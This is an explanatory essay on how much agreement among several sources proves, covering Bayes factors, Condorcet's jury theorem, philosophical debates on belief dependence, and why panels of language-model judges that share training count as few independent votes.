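# Counting independent sources of judgement, and why language models that err together count as few witnesses

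## What it means to count sources of judgement

Anyone who consults several sources of judgement, such as people, measuring instruments or AI models, has to decide how much their agreement proves. That depends on how many of them could have gone wrong separately. Mathematicians and philosophers have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly with witnesses and juries in mind. It now also arises with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because developers often put one question to several models and act on the majority's answer.

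In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers a thousand pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs. Someone who sees nine identical answers can count them as nine pieces of evidence or suspect that there is only one. If the models had erred independently, their unanimous answer would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, but it was wrong on 29 of the 319 pairs, or 9.1%.

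Each model alone was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the thousand pairs, so the unanimous answers did deserve more trust than a single model's, though far less than nine separate judgements would have earned. Kohli's estimate is that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, arrived at nearly the same figure for a panel of 32. (Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and there "wrong" means only out of step with most people.)

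A source is anything that answers a question, such as a person, an instrument or a model, and its judgement is the answer it gives. An error is a judgement that differs from the true answer. A source's reliability is the probability that its judgement is correct on a given class of questions. For example, a doctor who reads most chest scans correctly may still miss one rare disease most of the time. These definitions apply only to questions that have a true answer, which excludes pure matters of taste.

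### Weighing reports by odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, which tells how a report should change the probability of a claim, takes its simplest form in odds:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The Bayes factor is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For a claim A and a report E, Bayes' rule gives P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E). The same rule holds with "not A" in place of A. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E) and gives the line above.

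Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, illustrate the rule with Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, using figures they chose for teaching. One person in 15,000 has it. Certain eye abnormalities occur in 70% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, a Bayes factor of 10. A wrist test is positive in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, a factor of 9. For a patient with both signs, the combined factor is 90, which raises the odds of disease from 1:14,999 to about 6:1,000. The disease is still improbable, despite the strong evidence, because it is so rare.

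The multiplication of 10 by 9 needs a licence, and the licence is conditional independence. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is fixed, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, for reports E1 and E2 on a claim A:

P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A) and P(E2 | E1, not A) = P(E2 | not A)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes witnesses as independent when the fact they report on "screens off" one testimony from the other.

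Two good witnesses to one event ought to give matching reports, since both respond to what happened, so it would be wrong to require their reports to be unconditionally independent. Orloff and Bloom illustrate the difference with five dice that have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone draws one at random and rolls it twice. Before the first roll, the chance that the second will show 11 is about 2.7%. After a first roll of 7, it is about 3.7%, because a 7 rules out the two smallest dice. If an observer already knows which die was drawn, the first roll carries no information about the second, so the rolls are conditionally independent even though they are not independent.

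Suppose nine sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. On its own, each report has a Bayes factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Starting from even odds, one report brings the probability to 70%. Nine agreeing, conditionally independent reports multiply the odds by (7/3)^9, to about 2,050 to 1, which is a probability of 99.95%. If eight of the nine merely repeat the first, which is complete dependence, each of the eight has a Bayes factor of 1 once the first is known, and the probability stays at 70%. A reader who sees only the nine matching answers can't tell which case applies. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) observe in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

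Opposing reports cancel out. When 14 independent advisers of this quality split 8 to 6, the six minority votes offset six of the majority's votes, leaving two. The majority's answer therefore has a probability of 84.5%, the same as if only two advisers had reported and they had agreed.

The number of possible answers matters too. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement among rather unreliable witnesses can firmly establish a story, because there are so many possible false stories that two false witnesses are unlikely to pick the same one. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a source that is right 70% of the time spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. One report then favours the answer it names over any particular rival by 21 to 1, compared with 7 to 3 when there are only two possible answers.

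Lewis added that each witness must have some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour held that enough agreement among independent witnesses could justify belief even if none of them had any initial credibility. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right on the standard definitions. A worthless report has a Bayes factor of 1, so multiplying the odds by any number of such factors leaves them unchanged. Defenders of BonJour's position have since replied by changing the definitions of independence or of worthlessness.

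### Why raw agreement cannot measure dependence

How often two sources agree is a poor test of whether they are independent, because good sources agree simply by being right. If two independent sources have accuracies a1 and a2, both are right with probability a1 × a2 and both are wrong with probability (1 − a1) × (1 − a2). On a yes-or-no question they agree in either case, so two independent sources that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions (0.81 + 0.01). At 95% accuracy they agree on 90.5%, a figure that *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives as a reason to distrust raw agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the same warning about language models.

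How often two sources agree can be a badly misleading measure of their independence. If two sources are each right 60% of the time, and one copies the other on half the questions and judges for itself on the rest, they agree on 76% of questions. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time agree more often than that.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks with human observers, points out that when two deciders are both nearly always right, the few trials they get wrong are the most informative. Two independent sources that are each wrong on 10 questions out of 100 should share about one of those errors. If they share eight, something links them, though the link may be only that the same questions are hard for everyone.

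### Condorcet's jury theorem

Most arguments for asking more sources go back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, state its two premises: the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability, above one half, of voting for the correct option. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards one as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties).

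The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the result by comparing the votes to tosses of a single coin biased towards the truth. As the number of tosses grows, the share of correct votes settles near the coin's bias, which is above one half, so a wrong majority becomes less likely.

If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is correct when at least five of them are. The probability that five particular voters are right and the other four wrong is 0.7^5 × 0.3^4, and there are 126 ways to choose the five, so the probability of exactly five correct votes is 17.2%. The same calculation gives 26.7% for six, 26.7% for seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for nine. Adding these gives the majority about a 90% chance of being correct. With three such voters the chance would be 78%, and with 25 it would be about 98%.

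All nine are right only 4% of the time, so such a panel will nearly always look divided. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that even among 20 independent advisers with 90% accuracy, at least two will take each side in about 61% of cases, while the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time. Independent sources should disagree sometimes, so if a panel hardly ever disagrees, either the questions are easy or its members are making the same errors.

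Both premises matter. If the nine voters are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. A failure of independence is harder to notice. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that sort the speakers in recordings of city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. All three run on the same underlying AI model but receive different input. If they were independent, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best classifier alone. The paper attributes this to weak correlation, but a shortfall of more than six points suggests considerable dependence.

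Keeping voters apart does not make them independent in the sense the theorem needs. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a court in which guilt is easier to recognise than innocence. If one juror votes correctly, the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so the other jurors are more likely to be correct too, even if none of them have spoken to each other. Holding the true answer fixed removes this link. The theorem still holds if the jurors' votes are independent given the true answer, provided that each juror is right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Even with the true answer fixed, however, jurors who have all heard the same lying witness will tend to err together, and this shared evidence limits what any number of them can establish.

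### Language models as sources

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numerical weights, processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then refines this base model, partly on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human ratings, another model or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, an automatic check. Some developers also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Two models with different names and owners can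 therefore share much of their training.

A judge model is a language model that grades or checks outputs in place of a human. It might decide whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a response to a distressed user is safe. Human grading is slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues describe using judge models to score other models and to label the data on which developers train further models, so a judge's errors can end up in another model's training. Developers use panels of judges to guard against the quirks of any one model. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to use three or more judges and take a majority vote for yes-or-no verdicts and an average for scores. Following Condorcet's reasoning, developers hope that models from different companies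 will make different mistakes and so outvote one another's errors.

### Accuracy, independence and diversity

Whether that hope is justified depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. The first is accuracy, meaning how often each source is right. If nine people in separate rooms answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, their answers are independent, but their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right, because each of them does no better than chance.

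Two sources are independent if, once the true answer is known, one's judgement doesn't help predict the other's. Nine copies of a model that is right 95% of the time are highly accurate, but if they always give the same answer, they count as one source.

Diversity, or more exactly epistemic diversity, is the variety of distinct claims or viewpoints in a body of answers. Many writers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, for example, applies it to differences in background, information and reasoning, and treats independence between judgements as the way a mathematical model represents those differences. In the narrower sense, answers can have either diversity or independence without the other. Nine newspapers may rewrite one agency dispatch, each with its own style, emphasis and added opinions, and all repeat its mistake. Nine chemists who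 each test a separate sample of a liquid for the same molecule, with their own equipment, may submit identical one-word reports that are still independent evidence.

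## When a second opinion adds nothing

An opinion that depends completely on another adds no support to the claim they share, as with the newspapers that rewrite one agency dispatch. Philosophers who disagree about much else accept this principle. Adam Elga, who thinks people should revise their beliefs when an equally competent person disagrees, called it "completely uncontroversial" in 2010. Thomas Kelly, who often defends standing firm, wrote in the same year that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Jennifer Lackey rejected the principle in 2013, and the debate since then has mostly been about what makes one opinion depend on another.

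Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) starts with a student who cheats on a logic exam. Unable to solve a problem, the student looks at the answers of three classmates, Anna, Beth and Chad, who are about equally good at logic. Anna has answered that a statement p is false, while Beth and Chad have answered that it is true. Two reliable classmates outweigh one, so the student should write that p is true. But if the student saw Chad copy from Beth, Chad's answer seems to add nothing to Beth's, and the student has no reason to prefer either answer.

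### Goldman's followers and Coady's objection

Alvin Goldman argued for the principle in 2001 with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose the guru asserts a hypothesis H and a follower agrees. The Bayes factor for the two reports together is the product of two fractions:

P(guru asserts H | H) / P(guru asserts H | not H)

P(follower agrees | guru asserts H, and H is true) / P(follower agrees | guru asserts H, and H is false)

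A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru, whether the guru is right or wrong. The second fraction is therefore 1/1, and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds we had after hearing the guru. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute by Alves and Posselt, gives the derivation. The result holds for any number of followers, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

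A follower's agreement can add nothing even when the follower doesn't always agree. Someone who repeats 80% of the guru's true claims and 80% of the false ones has a factor of 0.8/0.8, which is again 1. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion adds support only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. If a colleague accepts 80% of the guru's true claims and only 40% of the false ones, the colleague's agreement doubles the odds that a claim is true. According to Goldman, this can happen if the colleague reaches the belief without going through the guru, as a second eyewitness does, or hears the guru's reasons and tests them before accepting the conclusion.

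A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman imagined a world with more creationists than evolutionary biologists. He thought a layperson there would still have no reason to side with the creationists, because he believed they depended more heavily on a few leaders than the biologists did.

David Coady objected in 2006 that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt explain it, Goldman assumes that the probability of H stays the same when a listener learns that the follower agrees too. Coady replied that these probabilities measure how far it is rational to believe something on the available evidence, which can include a follower's agreement. People usually follow someone for a reason. Those who repeat a weather forecast may be poor meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, in which case their trust is evidence of the forecaster's reliability.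 Coady calls this ability to recognise experts meta-expertise.

Coady is right about many real followers, but the arithmetic still holds. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right half the time. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a yes-or-no forecast from this person has a 70% chance of being right. A neighbour who knows the forecaster's record, but nothing about the weather, repeats every forecast from a good forecaster and one in five from a bad one. If the neighbour repeats today's forecast, the chance that it is right rises to 83%. Most true forecasts come from good forecasters, so the neighbour repeats 71% of the true ones and only 33% of the false ones. By Goldman's own test, this neighbour is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector. But Coady's argument does not remove the limit on what such neighbours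 can add. A whole street of them could at most establish that the forecaster is a good one, who is still wrong one time in ten.

Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument from meta-expertise persuasive for science. Climate scientists can tell which of their colleagues are competent, so the fact that most of them accept human-caused climate change is evidence for it, even if many rely on the work of a few. Alexandra is not persuaded when Coady extends the argument to rumours. Coady argues that people tend to pass on only what they find plausible, so a widespread rumour has survived many checks. But people who share a false belief will find the same false rumours plausible, as anti-Semitic populations in medieval Europe did with the blood libel, the accusation that Jews murdered Christian children. When everyone judges a rumour by the same prejudice,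 their checks count as only one. Workplace rumours, however, do tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread. Alexandra's explanation is that employees have a stake in the truth, often hold relevant information themselves and know which colleagues to believe.

### Lackey's case against the principle

Lackey argued against a narrower version of the principle, which concerns only epistemic peers. She counts two people as peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally able to assess it. Barnett sees a good reason for this restriction. Chad's answer might count for little because he is bad at logic rather than because of copying, and comparing only peers separates the two explanations.

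Suppose two specialists read the same new book and both come to accept its thesis. Their beliefs depend only partly on the book, because each has also used some expertise of their own. A layperson who hears from both therefore has more reason to believe the thesis than one who hears from only one of them. So the principle could be true only where a belief rests wholly on someone else's word.

Such reliance can still be critical. Lackey calls it autonomous when the person assesses how reliable the source is, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already believe. Alves and Posselt adapt one of Lackey's cases to a pizza that may have made a coeliac patient ill. Two food analysts test a sample. Catarina reports traces of gluten and Daniel reports none. A third analyst, Abigail, was absent from the test, but hears both accounts and sides with Catarina because she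 knows and trusts her. Abigail's belief rests entirely on Catarina's word, but she would have rejected the report if it had clashed with what she knows about food analysis. Her trust is also some evidence that Catarina deserves it. Lackey adds that someone who asserts a claim takes responsibility for it, so listeners can hold them to account. On Lackey's view, Abigail's opinion therefore adds support to Catarina's.

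The same can happen in the exam. Chad may check Beth's working before he copies her answer, and a checked answer is more likely to be right than Anna's unchecked one. Or he may skip the working but satisfy himself that Beth is good at logic, which gives him a little more evidence that she is reliable than he has for Anna.

Lackey agrees that Chad's answer adds nothing if he copies blindly. But someone who would repeat any answer, however absurd, is not forming beliefs rationally. He is therefore no peer of Anna or Beth, and a principle about peers doesn't apply to him. Supposing that Anna and Beth are just as irrational is no defence of the principle, because then none of the three answers is worth much, whoever copied whom. Lackey concludes that a peer's opinion can add support even when it depends completely on another peer's.

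### One method with millions of users

Barnett's first reply concerns two meanings of "peer" that David Christensen distinguished in 2014. Rationality peers are equally likely to form rational beliefs about a question, and accuracy peers are equally likely to form true ones. A student who solves problems properly may get the same marks as one who regularly makes two mistakes that cancel out, so the two are accuracy peers but not rationality peers. A blind copier is always exactly as accurate as the person copied. If peers are people of equal accuracy, Chad the parrot is Beth's peer, and only the principle explains why his answer adds nothing. Barnett concedes that this does not refute Lackey, who explicitly meant rationality peers. It does matter for Elga, one of Lackey's targets, who meant accuracy peers.

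The second reply works on either meaning. A chicken-sexer tells male from female chickens by looking at them. Barnett imagines one called Dawn, who uses method A, which goes by how a chicken moves its head. Millions of others use method B, which goes by how it struts. Each method gives the right answer for 90% of chickens, everyone has equally good evidence for their own method, and nobody ever misapplies it. When a chicken walks past, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male. How confident should an onlooker be about the chicken's sex if they know all this but can't use either method?

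Barnett argues that the onlooker should give the two sexes equal odds. One of the methods has failed on this chicken. Since the methods are equally reliable, there must be as many chickens that only A gets wrong as chickens that only B gets wrong, and nothing indicates which group this one belongs to. The millions who use method B are all competent and rational, and may each have discovered it without copying anyone, but their shared verdict still counts as only one opinion.

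A defender of Lackey could say that Dawn and the others have evidence for different methods and so are not peers. Barnett replies that everyone might know both methods and just happen to use different ones today. The example also works without Dawn. If one user of method B judges a chicken male, the onlooker should be 90% confident that it is, and should still be 90% confident after hearing the same from a million more users.

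A second user's agreement adds nothing only if nobody misapplies the method. Suppose each user slips one time in ten, independently of the others, and a slip reverses the verdict. A single user is then right 82% of the time, either because the method is right and the user applies it properly (81%) or because two mistakes cancel (1%). If two users agree, the confidence rises to 89%, and if three agree, it rises to 89.9%. More users can't raise it past 90%, because they only help to establish what method B indicates about this chicken, and the method itself is right 90% of the time. Two independent judges who were each right 82% of the time would already give 95% by agreeing.

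### Agreement that an observer could predict

The users of method B show that one person's belief can depend on another's without either person influencing the other. Barnett therefore defines dependence by what an observer can predict. Chad's belief about p is completely dependent on Beth's if it is rational to be certain, in advance, that Chad would arrive at his belief given that Beth arrived at hers. The two beliefs together then provide exactly as much evidence as Beth's alone. "In advance" means setting aside what we know of Chad's actual conclusion, since otherwise every known opinion would be trivially predictable. An observer may still learn about the set-up late, so someone who hears a million verdicts and only afterwards finds out that they all came from one method should then count them as one.

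The definition also covers a contrarian Chad who always writes the opposite of Beth's answer. His answers are as predictable from hers as if he had copied them, and Barnett calls this perverse dependence. The two students cannot both be reliable, because whenever one is right the other is wrong.

In Lackey's double-checking case, the result of applying the definition depends on how Chad checks. If he goes through Beth's working but never changes an answer, the observer can predict that they will agree, so his agreement adds no support. Suppose instead that he finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes and leaves her correct answers alone. If Beth is right 5/6 of the time, they agree on a right answer in ten cases out of twelve and on a wrong one in one. Their agreement then makes the answer 91% likely to be right, compared with 83% for Beth's answer alone. Lackey's verdict that checking adds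 support is correct here, and so is the principle, because Chad's answer was no longer certain to match Beth's.

The vetted source looks like a harder case for Barnett. Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but only after judging her reliable, so it seems that his agreement should help. If the observer does not yet know how Chad judged her, his agreement can count as evidence, because he might have refused to copy. If the observer already knows that Chad judged her reliable, his agreement is certain and adds nothing. The support for Beth's answer comes from Chad's good opinion of her, which Barnett separates from his agreement by supposing that Chad falls ill and misses the exam. His good opinion still counts, although he never writes an answer. The same distinction resolves much of the disagreement between Goldman and Coady. The neighbour's trust in the forecaster is evidence, but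 hearing the neighbour repeat the forecast adds nothing once a listener has taken that trust into account.

An opinion can also be predictable from several others combined, even when no single one of them is enough to predict it. Suppose a student asks three reliable friends who work independently, and adopts whichever answer most of them give. If each friend is right 5/6 of the time, the student is right about 93% of the time, more often than any of the friends. But the student's answer adds nothing for someone who has already seen the friends' three answers, because it can be worked out from them.

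Random noise complicates the definition. Before answering, Chad rolls a die. On a six he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. If Beth is right 5/6 of the time, Chad is right about 72% of the time, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers. His answer still adds nothing for anyone who knows Beth's, because it can reveal only whether he rolled a six. Barnett accepts this and treats Chad's answer as a mixture of two sources, one already known (Beth) and one irrelevant (the die). Beth's answer is still useful to someone who already has Chad's, because his is a less reliable copy of hers.

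So a second opinion is worthless if we can predict it with certainty, but some less predictable opinions are worthless too. Goldman's comparison is the more general test. Once Beth has answered, the noisy copier agrees with her 5/6 of the time whether she is right or wrong, so the factor is 1.

Random copying creates a subtler puzzle. Anna and Beth are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Chad tosses a coin to decide which of them to copy, so he is also right 90% of the time. When Anna and Beth disagree, Chad has a 50% chance of being right whatever else the observer learns about them, which makes him look independent of them. His vote plainly should not break the tie, yet a vote from someone both reliable and independent should.

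Barnett resolves this by assigning the two descriptions of Chad to different states of knowledge. An observer who knows that Anna and Beth disagree must regard Chad as no more reliable than a coin flip. Without that knowledge, the observer can call Chad 90% reliable but can't treat him as independent of Anna and Beth. Learning that Anna was right would raise Chad's chance of being right to 95%, because he may have copied her, and learning that Anna and Beth disagree would lower it to 50%. Goldman's ratio gives the same result more directly, because when Anna and Beth disagree, Chad is equally likely to back p whether p is true or false.

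### How much independent agreement is worth

Barnett sets two conditions for complete independence. Supposing that p is true, learning what Beth believes about p must not change the probability that Chad arrives at his belief, and the same must hold supposing that p is false. Together, these conditions amount to conditional independence.

Suppose Beth and Chad meet both conditions, each is right 5/6 of the time, and p starts at even odds. If Beth says p is true, its probability rises to 5/6, or about 83%. Before either answers, the probability that both will be right is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, and the probability that both will be wrong is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. If Chad agrees with Beth, these are the only two possibilities, so the probability that they are right is 25/(25 + 1) = 25/26, or about 96%. Each answer multiplies the odds by 5, so the two together raise them to 25 to 1.

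Partial copying reduces this figure quickly. Suppose Chad copies Beth on half the questions and works independently on the rest. Out of 72 cases, both are now right in 55, compared with 50 if they worked independently. Both are wrong in 7, compared with 2. Copying adds five cases to each total, which raises the first by only a tenth but more than triples the second, so the odds in favour of an answer they share fall from 25 to 1 to about 8 to 1. Barnett imagines a similar pair facing two undercover logicians, who know every answer but deliberately err whenever a die shows six, each rolling a separate die. Each pair agrees on an answer, but the two answers differ, and all four people are right 5/6 of the time. If Chad copies half the time, the logicians' answer is about 76% likely to be right.

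More opinions can still help when they are moderately dependent. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, calculates a lower limit on how often the majority of a dependent group is right. Even with the worst possible pattern of dependence, the majority is right more often than the average member, provided that the dependence is not too large and the members are fairly competent.

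Some kinds of dependence make agreement more valuable. If Beth and Chad have complementary skills, so that at least one of them is strong on every question, they may rarely make the same mistake. In the extreme case, they are both right on two-thirds of the questions and disagree on the other third, where each is right half the time. Each is still right 5/6 of the time, but whenever they agree, they are certain to be right. Barnett thinks the extreme case is unlikely to occur in practice but milder versions are realistic.

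If Beth convinces Chad with an argument, his agreement can be anything from worthless to valuable as evidence, depending on how likely he was to accept a good argument from her and how likely he was to accept a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that he would have accepted either, his agreement adds little.

Dependence can also vary from one question to the next. In another of Barnett's cases, Beth notes her confidence beside each answer. Chad copies her answer when she is 90% confident, her highest level, and otherwise solves the problem himself. His answer adds something only when he solves the problem himself, so strictly, individual opinions are dependent or independent, rather than the people who hold them.

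### Isolation is not independence

In one version of the exam, neither Beth nor Chad copies, but their teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so the whole class tends to get the same problems right and wrong. Their answers would still be dependent if they sat in separate rooms, just as jurors' opinions can be dependent even if the jurors never speak to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann generalise the point by distinguishing four notions of independent opinion. Which one applies depends on the whole network of causes behind the opinions, including evidence that everyone has seen.

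Philosophers have sometimes treated thinking for oneself as if it guaranteed independence. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), calls experts autonomous to the extent that what other experts accept does not directly influence what they themselves accept when speaking as experts. Experts can weigh a colleague's arguments and remain autonomous, but not if they just take the colleague's word. Dellsén offers a proof that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a better guide to the truth when the experts are more autonomous.

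Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, agrees that autonomy is valuable but rejects Dellsén's proof. The proof equates greater autonomy with weaker probabilistic dependence, and it assumes that a more dependent group and a less dependent one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Since the dependent group agrees more often overall, all of its extra agreement must then fall on false hypotheses, which makes it less reliable. If Dellsén had instead assumed equal agreement on false hypotheses, the dependent group would have been more reliable. Judging whether dependence does harm therefore requires knowing enough about how the group reasons to tell whether its extra agreement falls on true or false hypotheses. Wright also observes that ten identical experts who decide autonomously are like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

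A developer can stop several language models from seeing one another's answers. This rules out copying, as with the chicken-sexers who discovered method B on their own, but the models may still reach the same wrong answer in the same way.

Asking one model the same question in many separate sessions is the closest equivalent to method B. If the model always gave the same answer, every other run could be predicted from the first, so a thousand runs would count as one. But language models usually generate words partly at random, so runs can differ, and the chicken-sexers who sometimes slip are a better comparison. Suppose a model's usual answer is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and each run gives that usual answer nine times out of ten. As before, confidence is 82% after one run and 89% after two that agree, and it never exceeds 90%. Repeating the question averages out the random variation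 between runs but doesn't correct errors in the model's usual answer. Unpredictable runs aren't necessarily worth more, since a model that effectively answers at random provides no evidence however often it runs.

It is harder to judge how independent different models are, because nobody can stipulate what they have in common the way Barnett does for his chicken-sexers. Kohli's panel has about two effective votes, which puts it much closer to complete dependence than to full independence.

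## Why shared evidence limits what a group can know

Jurors who never speak to one another can still err together, and so can language models from separate companies, often because of a common cause, which is something that influences several sources at once. Drawing a diagram can help identify common causes. The diagram includes the true answer, each source's judgement and anything else that matters, with an arrow from each item to whatever it directly influences.

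In the simplest diagram, the only arrows run from the true answer to each judgement. The true answer is then the only common cause, so the judgements are independent once it is fixed, as Condorcet's theorem requires.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that a defendant's guilt or innocence affects jurors' votes only through the evidence. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit should infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The votes are therefore still linked when guilt or innocence is fixed, and become independent only when the evidence is fixed.

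### Shared evidence, conferring and shared background

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, imagine a patient waiting for a diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may rely on the same test results (shared evidence), one may have heard the other's opinion (conferring), or similar training may affect how reliable they both are (shared background). Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of several doctors who all took the same poor medical course. Their diagnoses deserve less trust as a group, even if they never confer.

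Conferring, shared evidence and a shared background can all produce the same record of errors. Suppose two doctors each give the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 80% of patients. If they erred independently, they would both be wrong about 4% of patients, but their records show 8%. Conferring would explain this if one doctor copied the other's diagnosis for a quarter of the patients. Shared evidence would explain it if both doctors read the same laboratory sample for each patient, the sample pointed to the right diagnosis for about 92% of patients, and each doctor read it correctly about 86% of the time. A shared background would explain it if their training led each of them to diagnose four-fifths of patients with about 90% accuracy and the rest with only 40%.

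We cannot tell from these figures which explanation is correct, and each calls for a different remedy. If the cause was shared evidence, giving each doctor a separate sample would bring the joint errors back to 4%, but it would not fix copying or bad training. Keeping the doctors apart would stop only the copying. If their training is at fault, the patient needs a doctor who trained elsewhere. This is why Pilditch and colleagues prefer causal diagrams to measures of correlation alone.

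They also calculate how much less a listener learns when sources share evidence. Two friends, Alex and Jessie, each predict a storm that had a 50% chance beforehand. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend relays a forecast correctly 80% of the time. After hearing Alex, a listener should be 68% confident that the storm will come. Jessie's agreement raises this to 82% if the friends relied on different forecasts, but only to 76% if they relied on the same one. As with the chicken-sexers who all use one method, more friends repeating the same forecast could never raise the listener's confidence above 80%, the accuracy of the forecast itself. More friends with separate forecasts could bring it close to certainty.

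People seem to overlook the difference between shared and separate evidence. *Shared Evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2019) describes an experiment in which 196 people judged whether a patient had a disease from the reports of laboratory technicians. Some participants learned that the first two technicians had examined the same cell sample, and others that they had examined different ones. Given the figures participants received, two positive reports should have raised the probability of disease from 50% to 85% if the technicians shared a sample, and to 89% if they did not. Participants' estimates did not reflect this difference. An error of four points would do little harm here, but the gap widens as more reports come in. People seem to grasp shared background more easily. In experiments by Madsen and colleagues, participants trusted sources less after learning that those sources had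 the same poor schooling.

### The ceiling on a jury's accuracy

Condorcet assumed that jurors are independent given the truth. Dietrich and List assume instead that jurors are independent given the evidence. They also assume that each juror is competent, meaning more likely than not to reach the ideal reading of the evidence. The ideal reading is the verdict that the best possible observer would reach from that evidence without knowing the truth. It can be false when the evidence is misleading, for example when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene.

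Their theorem is that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The proof has two steps. First, given any particular body of evidence, the votes are independent and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading, so by Condorcet's reasoning the probability that the majority matches it approaches one as the jury grows. This is true of every possible body of evidence, so a large enough jury almost always returns the ideal reading. Second, by definition, the ideal reading is true as often as the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors therefore averages out mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct a fault in the evidence itself.

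Suppose the evidence points to the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. A juror can be right by reading good evidence correctly (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), so a single juror is right 66% of the time. A majority of nine jurors reads the evidence correctly about 90.1% of the time, so its verdict is right with probability 0.9 × 0.901 + 0.1 × 0.099, or about 82%. With 25 jurors the probability rises to 89%, but no number of jurors can raise it above 90%.

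This ceiling is hard to see in a small jury. Nine fully independent voters who were each right 66% of the time would have a correct majority 84% of the time, only two points better than the nine jurors. With 25 voters the figure would be about 95%, six points better, and with enough voters it would approach 100%. In earlier models of dependence, jurors followed opinion leaders or belonged to schools of thought. These models kept Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough jury is almost certainly right, provided that the votes were not too highly correlated. Dependence of that kind only slowed the approach to certainty, whereas sharing all the evidence lowers the limit itself.

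Dietrich and List also calculate how confident an observer can be after a unanimous verdict. Let s be the probability that the evidence is sound and L the odds that a juror reads it correctly, here 7/3. If n jurors all vote guilty, their votes have a Bayes factor of

(s × L^n + 1 − s) / ((1 − s) × L^n + s)

As n grows, L^n becomes much larger than the other terms and the factor approaches s/(1 − s), which is 9 in this example. With nine jurors, the factor is already within half a percent of that limit. If the evidence could never mislead, the factor for nine jurors would be about 2,050. Agreement among any number of jurors is therefore at most slightly stronger evidence than agreement among three independent voters who are each right 66% of the time.

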